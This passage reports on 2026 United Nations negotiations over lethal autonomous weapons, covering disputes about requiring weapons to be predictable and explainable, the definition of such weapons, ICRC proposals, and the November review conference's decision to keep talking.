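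These provisions concern the predictability of effects, but the draft does not use the words "predictable" or "explainable". It comes closest to explicability where it calls for understandable interfaces, and for people to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations through testing, guidance and training.

By the United Nations group's final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, a new paragraph called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Mexico and Peru supported all four requirements. Australia wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", because a system need only be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. Britain's delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are widely used technical terms with no distinct legal meaning. She also wanted the text to say that a system's behaviour should be explainable to the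 people who decide on its development and use. Specifying the audience would have improved the text, since an explanation that helps an engineer may be useless to a commander.

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a new draft on 3 September. He told the United Nations group that some delegations did not accept the paragraph's terms as agreed legal terms, and that he had added wording to clarify them. He had also changed a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon into a duty to ensure that they can understand it, because actual understanding is hard to guarantee. The change is realistic, but a state might now satisfy this part of the text by providing a good manual, even if nobody reads it. Chile told the group that it regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing as predictability, reliability and traceability.

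The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. In den Bosch later presented it to a committee preparing for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. He said its risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This requirement is closer to predictability than to explicability because it concerns what a weapon will do.

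The report also defines an autonomous weapon in a way that could make reviews harder. The legal scholar Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, whereas the final version covers any combination "operating together". The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing. Sari doubts it, because in a network of sensors and weapons, the sensor that finds the target and the weapon that strikes it may change from one attack to the next. He suggests that under the final wording, equipment that is not itself a weapon might need an Article 36 review. For instance, if the minehunting boat shared its sonar pictures with an armed submarine drone, a reviewer might have to consider the two together, without knowing beforehand which combinations would occur.

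Turkey told the United Nations group that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. It also insisted that the report created no new legal obligations and that each state would review weapons according to its own existing duties.

In a working paper for the same session, the ICRC (2026) asked states to keep all the draft elements and add two limits. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Both would make it easier to foresee what a weapon will attack. A tank is a military objective wherever it is, but a bridge becomes one only through its use, location or purpose, and the legality of attacking a person can depend on whether they have just surrendered.

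At the review conference in November, states did not agree to negotiate a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they will keep talking until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. In September, Russia had argued that existing law already covers these weapons and said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.
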